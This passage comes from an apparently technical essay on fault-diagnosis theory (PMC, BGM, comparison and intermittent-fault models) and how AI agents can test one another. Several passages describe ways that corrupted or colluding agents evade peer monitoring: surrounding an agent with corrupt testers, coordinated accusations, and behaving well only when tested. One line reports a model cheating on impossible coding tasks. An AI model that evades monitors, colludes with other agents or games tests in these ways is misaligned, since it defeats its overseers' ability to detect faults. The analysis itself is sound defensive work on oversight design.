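A related measure, *g-good-neighbour diagnosability*, assumes that every sound member has at least *g* sound neighbours. Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A general approach to deriving diagnosability results of interconnection networks*, stress that it isn't a simple extension of the conditional measure, because it places no requirement on the neighbours of faulty members. For hypercubes, Liu, Hu and Gao (2018), in *The g-good neighbor conditional diagnosability of locally exchanged twisted cubes*, give the formula as 2ᵍ(*d* − *g* + 1) − 1, for *g* up to *d* − 3. With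 1,024 members it gives these values:

| Sound neighbours assumed for each sound member | Faulty members the reader can always locate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 19 |
| 2 | 35 |
| 3 | 63 |
| 5 | 191 |
| 7 | 511 |

The formula reflects the size of the smallest group that faulty members could surround without breaking the assumption. If every sound member has a sound neighbour, faulty members can't surround a single sound member, but they can surround a linked pair. The pair has 18 other neighbours. If all 18 are faulty, the reader can't tell whether the pair is faulty too, which would bring the total to 20, so the guarantee holds only up to 19 faulty members. If every sound member has seven sound neighbours, the guarantee holds up to 511, the maximum for any group of 1,024.

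*The g-good-neighbor diagnosability of product networks under the PMC model* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2025) works out when the *g*-good-neighbour measure has a value. In some networks the assumption rules out so many lists that the reader can always tell the remaining ones apart, so there is no largest number to report. The paper also gives exact values or bounds for grids and several other networks. *The cyclic diagnosability of Cayley graphs generated by transposition triangle-free unicyclic graphs* assumes instead that removing the faulty members would break the network into pieces, at least two of which contain a closed loop. For a family of networks with *d* links per member, where *d* is at least 11, the reader can then be sure of locating up to 5*d* − 10 faulty members. The smallest of these networks has almost 40 million members, and the reader can be sure of locating up to 45 faulty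 ones. Even with the extra assumption, the guarantee depends on the number of links per member and hardly at all on the size of the network.

### Would an adversary respect the assumption?

The argument for these assumptions is that they are very likely to hold. Cheng and colleagues call it "highly unlikely" that all of a member's neighbours are faulty, and Liu and colleagues say much the same about large systems. They are right if members fail independently. If 33 of the hypercube's 1,024 members fail at random, the chance that some member's ten neighbours are all faulty is less than one in a trillion.

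An adversary who can choose which agents to corrupt has no reason to choose at random. Corrupting one agent and its ten neighbours is enough to break the assumption. The damage may be limited, though. The other 1,013 members of the hypercube are sound and pass each other's tests. There are too many of them to be the faulty ones, so the reader can believe their accusations against the ten neighbours. Only the agent in the middle escapes detection.

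Shielding an agent from reliable testing takes as many corrupt agents as it has testers, and that number is much smaller in the layouts that AI teams use. In a two-way ring, both of the agent's neighbours must be corrupt. Under a coordinator, a corrupt coordinator is enough to leave every worker without a reliable test.

Neighbours may also become faulty together without a plan. An agent can mislead the agents that read its messages, and if those agents also test it, one fault can spread to all its testers. Wang and colleagues mention a related measure of network strength that came from studying how spy networks are subverted and is now used for failures that spread from neighbour to neighbour. Faults among AI agents that test the agents they work with seem closer to these spreading failures than to independent breakdowns.

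The larger guarantees are therefore hard to justify for AI agents that test their immediate colleagues. A team could make the assumption more plausible by choosing each agent's testers at random from the whole group and keeping the choices secret until the work is done. An adversary would then have to corrupt agents without knowing who will test whom. Otherwise, the safer figure is the ordinary diagnosability, which cannot exceed the least-tested agent's number of testers.

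## Can a group manage with fewer tests?

Identifying every faulty member from a single round of testing takes at least *nt* tests, where *n* is the number of members and *t* is the maximum number that may be faulty. A group of 100 with up to 49 faulty members therefore needs at least 4,900 tests. The number falls below 200 if whoever interprets the results can find the faulty members one at a time, or can choose each test after seeing the earlier results. In large groups, leaving a few members unclassified also greatly reduces the number of tests.

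### Finding one faulty member at a time

In sequential diagnosis, whoever reads the test results identifies at least one faulty member each round, and someone replaces it with a sound one. Testing continues until no member accuses another.

A team in which one coordinator and 50 workers test each other has a diagnosability of 1, but Ahlswede and Aydinian note that sequential diagnosis works on this layout up to the half limit, here 25 faulty members. Counting the workers who accuse the coordinator reveals whether it is faulty. If the coordinator is sound, only faulty workers accuse it, so there are at most 25 accusations. If it is faulty, at most 24 workers are faulty too, so at least 26 sound workers accuse it. A sound coordinator's own verdicts then identify every faulty worker. A faulty coordinator can be replaced, and its replacement can test the workers again. One round takes 100 tests,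 whereas locating 25 faulty members in a single round would take at least 1,275.

Preparata and colleagues' design needs *n* + 2*t* − 2 tests. Each member tests the next in a ring, and another 2*t* − 2 members also test member 1, giving it 2*t* − 1 testers.

- If more than *t* of them accuse member 1, it is faulty, because otherwise all its accusers would be.
- If fewer than *t* accuse it, at least *t* pass it. Member 1 is then sound, because otherwise it and everyone who passed it would be faulty, which is more than *t*.
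- If exactly *t* accuse it, either those *t* are faulty or member 1 and the *t* − 1 who passed it are. Both possibilities use up the whole limit, so everyone else in the group is sound.

Unless member 1 is faulty, the reader now knows a sound member. The reader follows the ring from that member to the first accusation, and the accused member is faulty. The original example uses 24 tests instead of 84 for a group of 14 members, up to six of them faulty.

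A plain ring needs only *n* tests, but it has to be larger than the half limit requires:

| Faulty members, at most | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members required by the half limit | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 |
| Members required in a one-way ring | 5 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 17 | 21 |

Sixteen members are too few when six may be faulty. Suppose members 4, 8, 12 and 16 receive accusations and everyone else receives approvals. Those four may be the faulty ones, but member 4 could be sound if members 1, 2 and 3 are faulty along with 8, 12 and 16, which makes six. Any one of members 8, 12 and 16 could be sound for the same reason, so the reader can't be certain that any particular member is faulty.

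With 17 members, this can't happen. The reader goes round the ring, cutting it after each accused member and ignoring that member's own verdict. Every piece contains at least one faulty member, because it ends in an accusation. If the accused member at the end of a piece is sound, everyone else in that piece is faulty. So if the member at the end of the longest piece were sound, the ring would have at least seven faulty members wherever the cuts fell. That is more than the assumed limit, so that member must be faulty.

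To handle an even number of faults *t*, the ring needs (*t*/2 + 1)² + 1 members, so the number of faults it can handle grows only with the square root of its size. A ring of 100 members can handle 17 faults. Ahlswede and Aydinian give a fast method that handles at least 17 faults in any connected network of 100 members where neighbours test each other.

After replacing a member, the group only needs to repeat the tests by and on the new member, which in a ring means two tests, because verdicts between the remaining members are still valid evidence. The replacement has to be sound, so a fresh copy of an AI agent will work if a bad message misled the old one, but not if the fault is in the model itself.

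### Choosing each test after seeing the earlier verdicts

In the factory puzzle, 51 of 100 machines are sound, and the inspector must find them all with as few tests as possible. The inspector can choose each test after seeing the results so far, an approach called adaptive diagnosis. Wildon solves the puzzle by first finding one machine that is certainly sound.

The inspector picks any machine as a candidate and has other machines test it, one after another. If the first passes it and the next two accuse it, accusations outnumber approvals, so the inspector rejects the candidate and sets all four machines aside. At least two of the four are faulty, because either the candidate is faulty and so is the machine that passed it, or the candidate is sound and both accusers are faulty. At most 47 of the other 96 machines are therefore faulty, and the inspector picks a new candidate from those 96.

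A candidate wins once its approvals equal the maximum number of faulty machines that could remain, which is 49 at first and 47 after the rejection just described. If the candidate were faulty, every machine that approved it would be faulty too, making one more faulty machine than the maximum. Some candidate must eventually win, because at least half of the machines set aside each time are faulty, so sound machines remain a majority of the rest.

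From then on, the winner does all the testing. It tests the machines that have not yet taken part and the rejected candidates. If a rejected candidate is sound, its accusers are faulty, and the winner still needs to test only the machines that passed it. If the candidate is faulty, the machines that passed it are also faulty, and the winner needs to test only its accusers. Finally, the winner tests the machines that approved it.

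This takes at most *n* + *t* − 1 tests, or 148 for the factory. In the worst case, the first candidate wins with 49 straight approvals and then has to test all 99 other machines. *Optimal Adaptive Parallel Diagnosis for Arrays*, by Yamada, Nomura and Ueno, reports that Blecher showed no method can guarantee fewer. This limit applies when the inspector knows only that at most 49 machines are faulty. If the inspector knows that exactly 49 are faulty, the last machine's status follows from the count, so 147 tests are enough.

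The faulty machines cause the most work when they tell the truth, because the inspector saves a test each time they get a sound candidate rejected. If they always lie, or always accuse, Wildon's formula gives an average saving of about five tests.

For 100 members, the numbers of tests compare as follows:

| Aim | At most 5 faulty | At most 17 faulty | At most 49 faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find all the faulty members in one round | 500 | 1,700 | 4,900 |
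| Find at least one in one round (ring or 1966 design) | 100 | 100 | 196 |
| Find all of them, choosing tests adaptively | 104 | 116 | 148 |

Wildon also tried building chains in which each member passes the next. Any faulty members in a chain come before the sound ones, so a member known to be sound can find the boundary by testing the middle of the chain, then the middle of whichever half is still in doubt, and so on. Three tests are enough for a chain of seven. In his simulations, this method needed about 4*n*/3 tests on average when sound members were only just a majority, or roughly 133 for a group of 100.

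The method in *Searching for knights and spies* finds a sound machine in at most 95 tests. It starts with 99 of the machines, each in a group of its own. The inspector repeatedly picks two groups of equal size and has one group's leader test the other's. If the tester approves, the groups merge under the leader it tested. If it accuses, the inspector sets both groups aside, since at least half of their members are faulty. When no two remaining groups are the same size, the leader of the largest is sound. If it were faulty, its whole group would be too, and that group is larger than all the other remaining groups together, so most of the 99 would be faulty.

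Finding a single faulty machine is slightly harder and can take 99 tests, even when the inspector knows there is one. After 98 tests, at least two machines may never have been tested. If every verdict so far was an approval, either of those two could be the only faulty machine.

Adaptive testing saves tests but can take a long time. In the worst case, all 148 tests involve the same machine, so if a machine can take part in only one test at a time, the inspector needs 148 rounds. *Fault Diagnosis in a Flash* (Beigel, Hurwood and Kahale, 1994) showed that ten rounds are enough for a group of any size if fewer than half its members are faulty, and that four are enough if at most 3% are. This is faster but can take more tests, up to 500 over ten rounds in a group of 100. Any method needs at least three rounds if two or more members may be faulty, because each round can include at most *n*/2 tests.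 Yamada and colleagues add that very large groups need at least five rounds if 49% or more of their members may be faulty.

The restriction to one test at a time may matter less for AI agents. Many agents can read the same log at once, so a candidate could receive dozens of verdicts in a single round.

### Leaving a few members in doubt

A reader can also save tests by accepting some uncertainty about who is faulty. In *t/t-diagnosis*, the reader lists at most *t* suspects, including every faulty member but possibly a sound one too. Thulasiraman, Das and colleagues report in *Correct Diagnosis of Almost All Faulty Units in a Multiprocessor System* that this can double the number of faults a network can handle without extra links. Under the ordinary definition, the reader can fail if all of one member's testers are faulty. With *t/t-diagnosis*, the reader can add that member to the list. Failure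 then requires a group of at least two members whose testers outside the group are all faulty, and two members can have twice as many testers as one.

At most one suspect is in doubt, but a member that nobody tests may end up on the list of suspects even when the whole group is sound. Thulasiraman and colleagues therefore also require that the reader can always recognise a group with no faults and can always locate a single fault. The reader can then finish in two rounds by replacing the members that are certainly faulty and testing again.

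The gain is much larger if the reader can leave more members unclassified. The hypercube with 1,024 members and ten links each has a diagnosability of only 10. But Ahlswede and Aydinian cite a theorem by Kleitman which implies that removing any 251 members leaves at least 513 connected. If the 251 are the faulty ones, neighbours among those 513 all pass each other. There are too many of them to be faulty, so the reader can be sure that at least half the group is sound.

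### Classifying almost everyone with a fixed number of links

The hypercube needs more links per member as it grows. Beigel, Kosaraju and Sullivan found that three links per member are enough to identify one sound member, or one faulty one, in a group of any size, even if some fixed fraction of the group is faulty. Alon and colleagues proved that a fixed number of links per member is enough to classify almost everyone if the network is a good enough expander.

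An expander is a network with few links per member in which every small set of members still has many neighbours outside it. For the theorem, linked members test each other, and δ is a small fraction below one eighth. The network must have two properties:

- Any set of at most 2δ*n* members has more neighbours outside the set than it has members.
- Any set of at least δ*n* members has a link to any separate set of at least *n*/4 members.

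If sound members outnumber faulty ones, even by one, the reader can then classify more than (1 − δ)*n* members with certainty, which is more than 99% of the group when δ is 1%. The number of links each member needs depends on δ but not on the size of the group, so the total number of tests grows in proportion to *n* instead of *n*². Random networks in which every member has the same, sufficiently large number of links are expanders of this kind, so a large group can get one by assigning testers at random.

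There is a fast method if the majority is slightly larger, with more than (1/2 + δ)*n* sound members:

1. Join every two linked members that approve each other. Like a loop of approvals, each resulting cluster is entirely sound or entirely faulty.
2. Find the cluster that contains more than half the group. It is too large to be faulty.
3. Believe everything its members report about their neighbours.

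The number of steps grows in proportion to the number of links. To see that the large cluster must exist, suppose that the largest sound cluster left out more than δ*n* of the sound members. The sound clusters could then be divided into two sets of at least δ*n* members each, the larger with more than *n*/4. By the second property, some member of one set would have a link to a member of the other. Both are sound, so they would approve each other and belong to the same cluster, a contradiction. The largest sound cluster therefore includes all but at most δ*n* of the sound members, which makes it larger than *n*/2. The only members left unclassified are those neither in this cluster nor linked to it, and by the second property there are fewer than δ*n* of them.

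With δ at 1%, this method needs just over 51% of the group to be sound. If the majority is smaller, there may be two clusters, A and B, each with slightly less than half the group. Because these clusters are linked but separate, one must be sound and the other faulty.

Only one of them can belong to a sound majority. Suppose that two lists of sound members both fitted the verdicts, each with more than half the group, one including A and the other B. Members on both lists would lie outside A and B, so there would be at most 2δ*n* of them. By the first property, they would have more outside neighbours than there are shared members. Those neighbours couldn't be on either list, because each belongs to a different cluster from the shared member it is linked to, so at least one of the two has accused the other. More members would therefore be on neither list than on both, and the two lists together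 would have at most *n* names. This is impossible, because each list has more than *n*/2.

So the verdicts contain the answer, but finding it may take far too long. The reader must determine which of A and B can be extended to a majority by adding smaller clusters that don't accuse each other. Alon and colleagues proved that deciding whether the verdicts allow a sound majority is NP-hard, even on an expander. In practice, a reader would want the slightly larger majority.

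A similar theorem covers networks where tests go only one way. The reader uses loops of approvals instead of mutual approvals, and the fast method needs more than (1/2 + 2δ)*n* sound members. Such a network can be built without short loops, so no two agents test each other and none can return a favourable verdict to its tester.

### Networks that are easy to break up

In a poorly connected network, a small number of faulty members can make it impossible to identify any sound member with certainty. For example, suppose every tenth member of a two-way ring of 100 is faulty, which divides the rest into ten stretches of nine. One whole stretch is faulty as well, for a total of 19 faulty members. Within each stretch, members pass each other, and those at the ends accuse the dividers next to them. The dividers accuse both their neighbours. All ten stretches look the same, so any of them could be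 the faulty one. Someone reading the results can't be certain that any particular member is sound, although 81 are.

As the ring grows, a smaller proportion of faulty members is enough to prevent the reader from identifying any sound member with certainty. In a ring of 40,000, 200 dividers and one stretch of 199 are enough, which is less than 1% of the group. Alon and colleagues prove that a small proportion is also enough in any network that falls into small pieces when a small fraction of its members is removed. This includes all sufficiently large planar networks (those that can be drawn on a flat surface without crossing links, such as grids).

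Jin and colleagues measure this weakness with the *critical number* of a network *G*, written *m*(*G*). It is the smallest number of corrupt members that can prevent the reader from identifying any sound member. For a coordinator with at least four workers, *m*(*G*) is 2. If the coordinator and one worker are corrupt, the coordinator can accuse every worker while all the workers accuse it. The reader knows that the coordinator is faulty but can't tell which worker is also faulty. Sequential diagnosis still works on this layout because it only requires finding a faulty member.

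The critical number *m*(*G*) depends on how easily the network breaks up. For any size *k*, let *S*(*k*) be the smallest number of members whose removal leaves only pieces of at most *k* members. An adversary can corrupt those *S*(*k*) members and one piece, as in the ring, so *m*(*G*) is at most the smallest value of *S*(*k*) + *k* over all *k*. Jin and colleagues proved that *m*(*G*) is at least half that value. For the two-way ring of 100, *m*(*G*) is therefore between 10 and 19.

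If at most *m*(*G*)/2 members are corrupt, the reader can find a sound member quickly without knowing *m*(*G*) or the number of corrupt members. As before, the reader removes accusing pairs until none are left, but then trusts the largest set of members linked by mutual approvals. Suppose there are *b* corrupt members and the reader removes *i* pairs, leaving a largest set of *k* members. Removing those 2*i* members breaks the network into pieces of at most *k* members, so *m*(*G*) is at most 2*i* + *k*, and *b* is at most *i* + *k*/2. Each removed pair includes at least one corrupt member, so at most *k*/2 corrupt members remain, which is too few to fill the largest set. If *b* is between *m*(*G*)/2 and *m*(*G*), the verdicts may still identify a sound member, but Jin and colleagues conjecture that finding it is NP-hard.

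The adversary has a harder problem. Jin and colleagues proved that no fast method can always find a set of members to corrupt that hides every sound member and is within a fixed multiple of the smallest possible size. The proof assumes that P ≠ NP and the Small Set Expansion Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard it is to find small, poorly connected parts of a network. A fast method exists if the adversary can corrupt more members than necessary, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the group's size.

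This asymmetry offers little protection to a small team of AI agents, because it concerns the hardest cases among large networks. A team of 20 has only about a million possible sets of members, and an adversary's computer could check them all. In many layouts, such as a team with a coordinator, the best choice is also obvious. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that real auditing networks may have very low critical numbers, and give the example of three powerful, corrupt institutions that nobody else can audit.

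## What if faulty members lie, collude or misbehave only sometimes?

The PMC model's guarantees hold even if faulty members collude. But many faulty members are only careless or confused, and knowing something about how they test others makes it possible to identify more of them or use fewer tests. Members that behave well whenever a colleague is watching are harder to identify, because even a sound tester may pass them.

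Nikolova (1991), in *System-Level Hybrid Fault Diagnosability with General Test Invalidation*, compared nine models that differ only in how faulty testers behave. A faulty tester may always pass sound members, always accuse them, or do either, and the same three options apply to faulty members. When everyone tests everyone, the half limit applies only in the four models where a faulty tester can both accuse sound members and pass faulty ones. The Reds and the Blues could produce identical verdicts only because the faulty camp did both.

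Suppose faulty testers never accuse a sound member, as with a careless AI reviewer that approves whatever it reads. Every accusation is then true, so a single sound member in a group of seven can expose the other six. If nobody accuses anybody and at least one member is sound, the whole group is sound.

### When even a faulty tester catches a faulty member

*A theory of diagnosability of digital systems* (Barsi, Grandoni and Maestrini, 1976) introduced what is now called the BGM model, in which a faulty tester may accuse a sound member but always accuses a faulty one. This is plausible when a test consists of many questions with known answers, because a faulty tester would pass a faulty member only if both happened to make the same mistakes.

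*A Diagnosis Algorithm for the BGM System Level Fault Model* (Meyer, 1983) points out that a single approval then proves a member is sound, whoever gave it. If everyone tests everyone else, two sound members are enough. They approve each other, which proves both are sound, so their verdicts correctly identify every faulty member. A group of seven can therefore locate five faulty members instead of three. One sound member is not enough, because it accuses the other six, and if they also accuse everyone else, any of the seven could be the sound one.

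If each member has at least *t* + 1 testers, the reader can easily find the faulty members by listing those that nobody passed. At least one of a sound member's testers is sound and passes it, while all of a faulty member's testers accuse it. Meyer shows that *t* testers per member can also be enough, with an extra condition on members that test each other. Without that condition, the reader may be unable to tell which of two members is sound. For example, A and B might test each other and share their other *t* − 1 testers, all of them faulty. If A or B is faulty too, they can accuse each other while the shared testers accuse both.

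Among AI agents, this model fits random error but not shared ignorance or sabotage. An agent that checks a colleague by redoing its work will usually notice a mistake even if it makes one itself, because two unrelated mistakes seldom give the same answer. But two agents with the same false belief will approve each other's work. Saboteurs can also pass each other, as members 5, 6 and 7 did in the earlier example of seven members, so a reader relying on the BGM model would clear all seven. The reader could still tell that an assumption was wrong, because these supposedly sound members made 24 accusations against each other.

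### Comparing two members' answers

A tester doesn't need the right answer if it can compare two members' answers to the same task. Chang and colleagues trace this approach to Malek, whose model has one comparator for the whole group. In this model, two members' answers match if both are sound and differ if one or both are faulty. When a trustworthy comparator checks every pair, any two members whose answers match must be sound, so two sound members are again enough.

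In Maeng and Malek's model, members compare their neighbours' answers, and a faulty member may report anything. Faulty members can then be reliably identified only if they again make up less than half the group. If exactly half are faulty, each half can report that its own members agree and that every other pair differs, so the reader can't tell which half is lying.

A mismatch also doesn't reveal which of the two members is faulty. Suppose C compares A with B, and the reader has to choose between a list of faulty members that names only A and one that names only B. The answers differ in either case, so the comparison doesn't help the reader choose. Comparing A with a member on neither list would help. If one list named two members that the other didn't, C could also compare those two, because their answers would match only if the list naming them was wrong.

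Three members can locate one faulty member by testing each other, but not by comparing answers. If A is faulty, B and C each report a mismatch, and A can report one too. If it does, the three reports are the same no matter which member is faulty.

The difference disappears in larger groups. Sengupta and Dahbura, in *On Self-Diagnosable Multiprocessor Systems* (1989), gave criteria and a fast method for locating faulty members by comparison. In their version of the model, each member compares every pair of its neighbours. Chang and colleagues proved that in most of the regular networks they studied, comparison can locate as many faulty members as direct testing. In a hypercube with ten links per member, both methods can locate up to 10 faulty members. Each member makes 45 comparisons, but if all members work on the same task, each does it only once.

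Wang and colleagues mention that comparison needs no extra hardware and can catch temporary faults as well as permanent ones. For AI agents, it suits tasks with one short correct answer, such as a calculation. Two sound agents would write different reports, and a strict comparator would count the difference as a fault. Comparison also works best against random errors, because agents that share a misconception may give the same wrong answer, and saboteurs can agree on one beforehand. Either match would look like evidence that both agents were sound.

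### Faults that strike at random

If an adversary can place up to 300 faulty members anywhere in a group of 1,000, each member needs at least 300 testers. If each member instead has an independent 30% chance of being faulty, about ten testers per member will usually be enough.

Lee and Shin describe a method by Scheinerman that achieves this. The reader looks for a set of members, larger than half the group, who are linked by loops of approvals. The reader accepts these members and everyone they approve, directly or through a chain of approvals, and convicts the rest. When testers are assigned at random, the method almost always classifies everyone correctly in very large groups if members have on average more than log(*n*)/(1 − *p*) testers. Here *n* is the number of members, *p* is the probability that a member is faulty, and log is the natural logarithm. For 1,000 members and a *p* of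 30%, the formula gives an average of 9.9 testers per member.

The logarithm comes from the risk that all of a member's testers are faulty. With exactly ten testers, that risk is 0.3 to the power 10, or about six in a million. Across 1,000 members, the chance that it happens to anyone is about 0.6%. In a larger group, it could happen to more members, so each member needs slightly more testers to keep the overall risk low. The faulty members may still coordinate their verdicts, as long as their positions are random.

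*Efficient diagnosis of multiprocessor systems under probabilistic models* shows that the total number of tests can grow only slightly faster than the size of the group if some members do more testing than others. As an illustration, suppose that nine members test everyone and the reader follows the majority. If each member has a 10% chance of being faulty, at least five of the nine are sound 99.9% of the time, and the reader then classifies the whole group correctly. The same nine could judge a million members, because the result depends on whether most of the nine are sound, not on which testers each member happens to get.

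An adversary who knows who is on the panel needs to corrupt only five of its nine members to make the reader convict or clear anyone. Choosing the panel at random after the adversary has chosen whom to corrupt restores the 99.9%, as long as no more than 10% of the group is corrupt. Random selection doesn't help if all the agents run on one model and the fault lies in that model, because all nine panel members are then faulty.

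### Accomplices that accuse each other

The half limit allows for faulty members that vouch for each other and accuse everyone else. A saboteur might also test honestly for a long time to build a good record. This gains it little in the PMC model, where the reader ignores reputations and sound testers have perfect records anyway. It could do more damage to some probabilistic methods. Lee and Shin explain that these require estimates of how often faulty testers give correct verdicts. A saboteur that has always told the truth makes those estimates too high.

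Researchers disagree about whether saboteurs would accuse their own side. Mukwembi and Mukwembi (2017) assume that corrupt members always report each other as truthful, because each wants to avoid being exposed. Under this assumption, when two neighbours test each other, mutual approval means that both are sound or both are corrupt, and an accusation in either direction means that exactly one is corrupt. In a connected network, the reader can therefore start from any member and divide the group into two camps. If the corrupt members are a minority, they are the smaller camp. In a two-way ring of 100 members, the reader could then locate as many as 49 corrupt ones, whereas the ring's ordinary diagnosability is 2.

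Jin and colleagues answer that corrupt members have good reason to betray each other if it helps the conspiracy, and that their near-optimal strategies for hiding every truthful member depend on such betrayals. In the attack described earlier on a two-way ring of 100, for example, ten corrupt dividers and a corrupt stretch of nine members accuse each other. Anyone who assumes that corrupt members never accuse each other will conclude that only the ten dividers are corrupt, and will clear the nine accomplices along with the 81 sound members.

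The argument from self-interest seems weaker for AI agents than for corrupt officials. If several copies of a model are pursuing the same goal, losing one may do the others little harm. Assuming that saboteurs will protect each other is therefore risky, even though it would save a great many tests.

### Members that misbehave only sometimes

Lee and Shin cite experiments in which more than 80% of the faults in real computer systems were temporary or intermittent. Mallela and Masson (1978), in *Diagnosable Systems for Intermittent Faults*, worked out when mutual testing can handle such faults. A sound tester can pass an intermittently faulty member that behaves well during the test, so its approval no longer proves that the member is sound. Its accusation still proves that the member is faulty, because a sound tester never accuses a sound member.

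Such faults can defeat the circular design for five members. For example, members 1 and 2 could be faulty but behave well when others test them, and both could accuse member 3.

| Tester | on 1 | on 2 | on 3 | on 4 | on 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0 | 1 | | |
| 2 | | – | 1 | 0 | |
| 3 | | | – | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | | | – | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | | | – |

If a reader assumes that faults are permanent, the only list of at most two faulty members that fits these verdicts is member 3 alone. Member 3 is not faulty, so the reader blames the wrong member with no sign that anything is wrong.

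It may be impossible to catch every intermittently faulty member, so Mallela and Masson aimed for a diagnosis that never labels a sound member faulty, even if it misses some faulty ones. This requires every member to have at least *t* + 1 testers. If a sound member had only *t*, all of them could be faulty and falsely accuse it, as in the example.

When each member has three testers, member 5 also tests member 3 and passes it. If member 3 were faulty, member 5 would be faulty for passing it, and member 4 would be faulty for passing member 5, making three faulty members. If members 1 and 2 were permanently faulty, member 5 would have accused them. No list of two or fewer permanently faulty members fits the results, so the reader knows that either somebody is misbehaving intermittently or the limit of two is wrong, and can test again.

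The circular design always gives this protection if each member tests the next *t* + 1 and the group has at least 2*t* + 1 members. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that the reader's list fits the verdicts but includes some sound members. Call them the framed members.
2. A sound member that isn't on the list passes any framed member it tests. The list would fit only if it had accused that member, so no such test can exist.
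3. All the framed members' testers from outside their own set are therefore faulty, which means that there are at most *t* of them.
4. But any set of up to *t* members in this design has at least *t* + 1 outside testers. If some gap between framed members contains at least *t* + 1 others, the nearest *t* + 1 all test the framed member that follows. If every gap is shorter, everyone outside the set tests a framed member, and there are at least *t* + 1 of them. This is a contradiction.

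*Intermittent Fault Diagnosability of Interconnection Networks* (2017) proves that having more than *t* testers for each member is also necessary and sufficient under the BGM model.

Nikolova describes how to combine repeated rounds of testing. The reader keeps every accusation from every round and continues until a list of faulty members fits them all. If everyone tests everyone, the half limit is then the same as for permanent faults. The diagnosis is never wrong, but it may be incomplete.

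Identifying members that misbehave only sometimes can take many rounds of testing. *Intermittent/Transient Faults in Computer Systems* (Masson, 1980) gives the example of seven members who each test three others. If members 1, 2 and 3 are permanently faulty, only their own nine verdicts are unpredictable, so there are 512 possible combinations of verdicts, or syndromes, and any of them is enough to identify all three. If members 1 and 2 are intermittently faulty, the five verdicts on them by sound members also become unpredictable. About 95% of the 16,384 syndromes then possible are useless for diagnosis.

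The number of repetitions needed depends on how often the fault shows. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22% of impossible coding tasks. At that rate, it takes 19 independent tasks to bring the chance of missing the fault below 1%.

Blough, Sullivan and Masson (1992), in *Intermittent fault diagnosis in multiprocessor systems*, studied a model in which each member is faulty with probability *p* and a sound tester catches a faulty member with probability *q*. As Lee and Shin describe their method, the reader compares the number of accusations against each member with a threshold. On average, at most a fraction *p* of a sound member's testers accuse it, and at least *q*(1 − *p*) of a faulty member's testers do. The threshold lies halfway between. Against faulty testers that always lie, the two fractions meet when *p* reaches *q*/(1 + *q*), and counting accusations no longer works:

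| Chance that a sound tester catches a faulty member | Faulty members must be fewer than |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 22% | 18% |

These are averages, so the method is reliable only when each member has enough testers, and that number must grow with the logarithm of the group's size. Lee and Shin tried it on a small example with two testers per member, a *p* of 1% and a *q* of 90%. A single accusation was enough to convict a member. The method then treated all of that member's verdicts as accusations, which led to more convictions until it had convicted the whole group.

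Repeating tests helps only if the fault has some chance of appearing in one. An agent that recognises tests and behaves well in all of them has a *q* of zero, so more tests won't expose it. Other members could still catch it by examining its ordinary work, provided it doesn't know which pieces they will examine.

### The models compared

The table shows the largest number of faulty members that a group of *n* can handle with enough testing, rounded down where necessary. It also shows a number of tests that is enough for a smaller limit, *t*.

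| Model | What a faulty tester may say | Largest *t* | Tests that are enough | AI misbehaviour that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No false accusations | Always passes sound members; anything about faulty ones | *n* − 1 | *nt* | Approving everything |
| BGM | Anything about sound members; always accuses faulty ones | *n* − 2 | *n*(*t* + 1) | Random error |
| Comparison by a trusted outsider | Nothing, since members don't test | *n* − 2 | *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons | Random error in tasks with one right answer |
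| Comparison by members (four or more) | Anything | (*n* − 1)/2 | *nt*(*t* − 1)/2 comparisons in most regular networks with *t* links per member | Random error in tasks with one right answer |
| Loyal colluders | Anything about sound members; always passes faulty ones | (*n* − 1)/2 | 2(*n* − 1) | Sabotage by agents that protect each other |
| PMC | Anything | (*n* − 1)/2 | *nt* | Shared ignorance or any sabotage |
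| PMC with randomly placed faults | Anything | Just under half, with high probability | Slightly more than *n* log(*n*)/(1 − *p*) | Independent breakdowns |
| Intermittent faults | Anything, and sound testers may pass faulty members | (*n* − 1)/2, but some may escape | *n*(*t* + 1) in each round | Good conduct under observation |

A team that doesn't know what kind of misbehaviour to expect can use the circular design with *t* + 1 testers for each member. Whoever reads the results can then locate up to *t* permanently faulty members, whatever they report, and won't label a sound member faulty if some of the faults are intermittent. For 21 members with up to ten faulty, this takes 231 tests per round, only 21 more than the minimum under the PMC model.

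## What if sound members make mistakes, and make the same ones?

Every method so far assumes that a sound tester never accuses a sound member. AI agents make such mistakes, and Jin and colleagues concede that many honest human auditors may also be unable to audit accurately. Counting every mistaken tester as faulty doesn't help. If 20 members all test each other and each verdict is right 80% of the time, a member has about a 1% chance of judging all 19 others correctly, so almost everyone would count as faulty.

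### What one wrong verdict does

Suppose everyone in the ring of five is sound, but member 2 mistakenly accuses member 3. A faulty member 3 could have led to exactly the same verdicts, so the reader wrongly concludes that member 3 is faulty and has no reason to doubt the result.

With more tests, the reader can notice the mistake, but the exact method can't correct it. Suppose seven sound members all test each other, and member 1 wrongly accuses member 2. If member 2 were faulty, the five members who passed it would be faulty too. If member 1 were faulty, the six who passed it would be faulty too. No list of three or fewer faulty members fits these results, so the method gives no answer, even though one accusation alongside 41 approvals is little cause for concern. Even if each verdict is right 99% of the time, there is a 34% chance that at least one of the 42 is wrong.

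Alon and colleagues' method for large networks is just as fragile, because it groups together neighbours that approve each other. If a sound member mistakenly approves a faulty neighbour, the neighbour can approve it in return. The method then merges a sound cluster with a faulty one, however large the clusters are.

### Choosing the most probable explanation

If sound testers can err, one contradictory verdict doesn't rule out a list of suspects, so the reader has to consider how probable each list is. Maheshwari and Hakimi brought probability into the theory in 1976. In their model, as Chang and colleagues describe it, each possible set of faulty members has a probability before any testing, and the reader must be able to identify every set whose probability is at least some value *p*. If all members are equally likely to fail, and more likely to be sound than faulty, this amounts to a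 limit on the number of faulty members. If some are less reliable than others, the guarantee covers larger sets when their members are less reliable.

To allow for mistaken verdicts as well, the reader can multiply a list's initial probability by the probability of each verdict if that list were correct. Suppose the ring of five again produces a single accusation, by member 2 against member 3, each member has a 10% chance of being faulty, and faulty testers answer at random. If sound testers are right 99% of the time, it is 5.6 times as probable that only member 3 is faulty as that no one is. If they are right only 80% of the time, it is 3.6 times as probable that no one is faulty. The two explanations are equally probable at about 94%.

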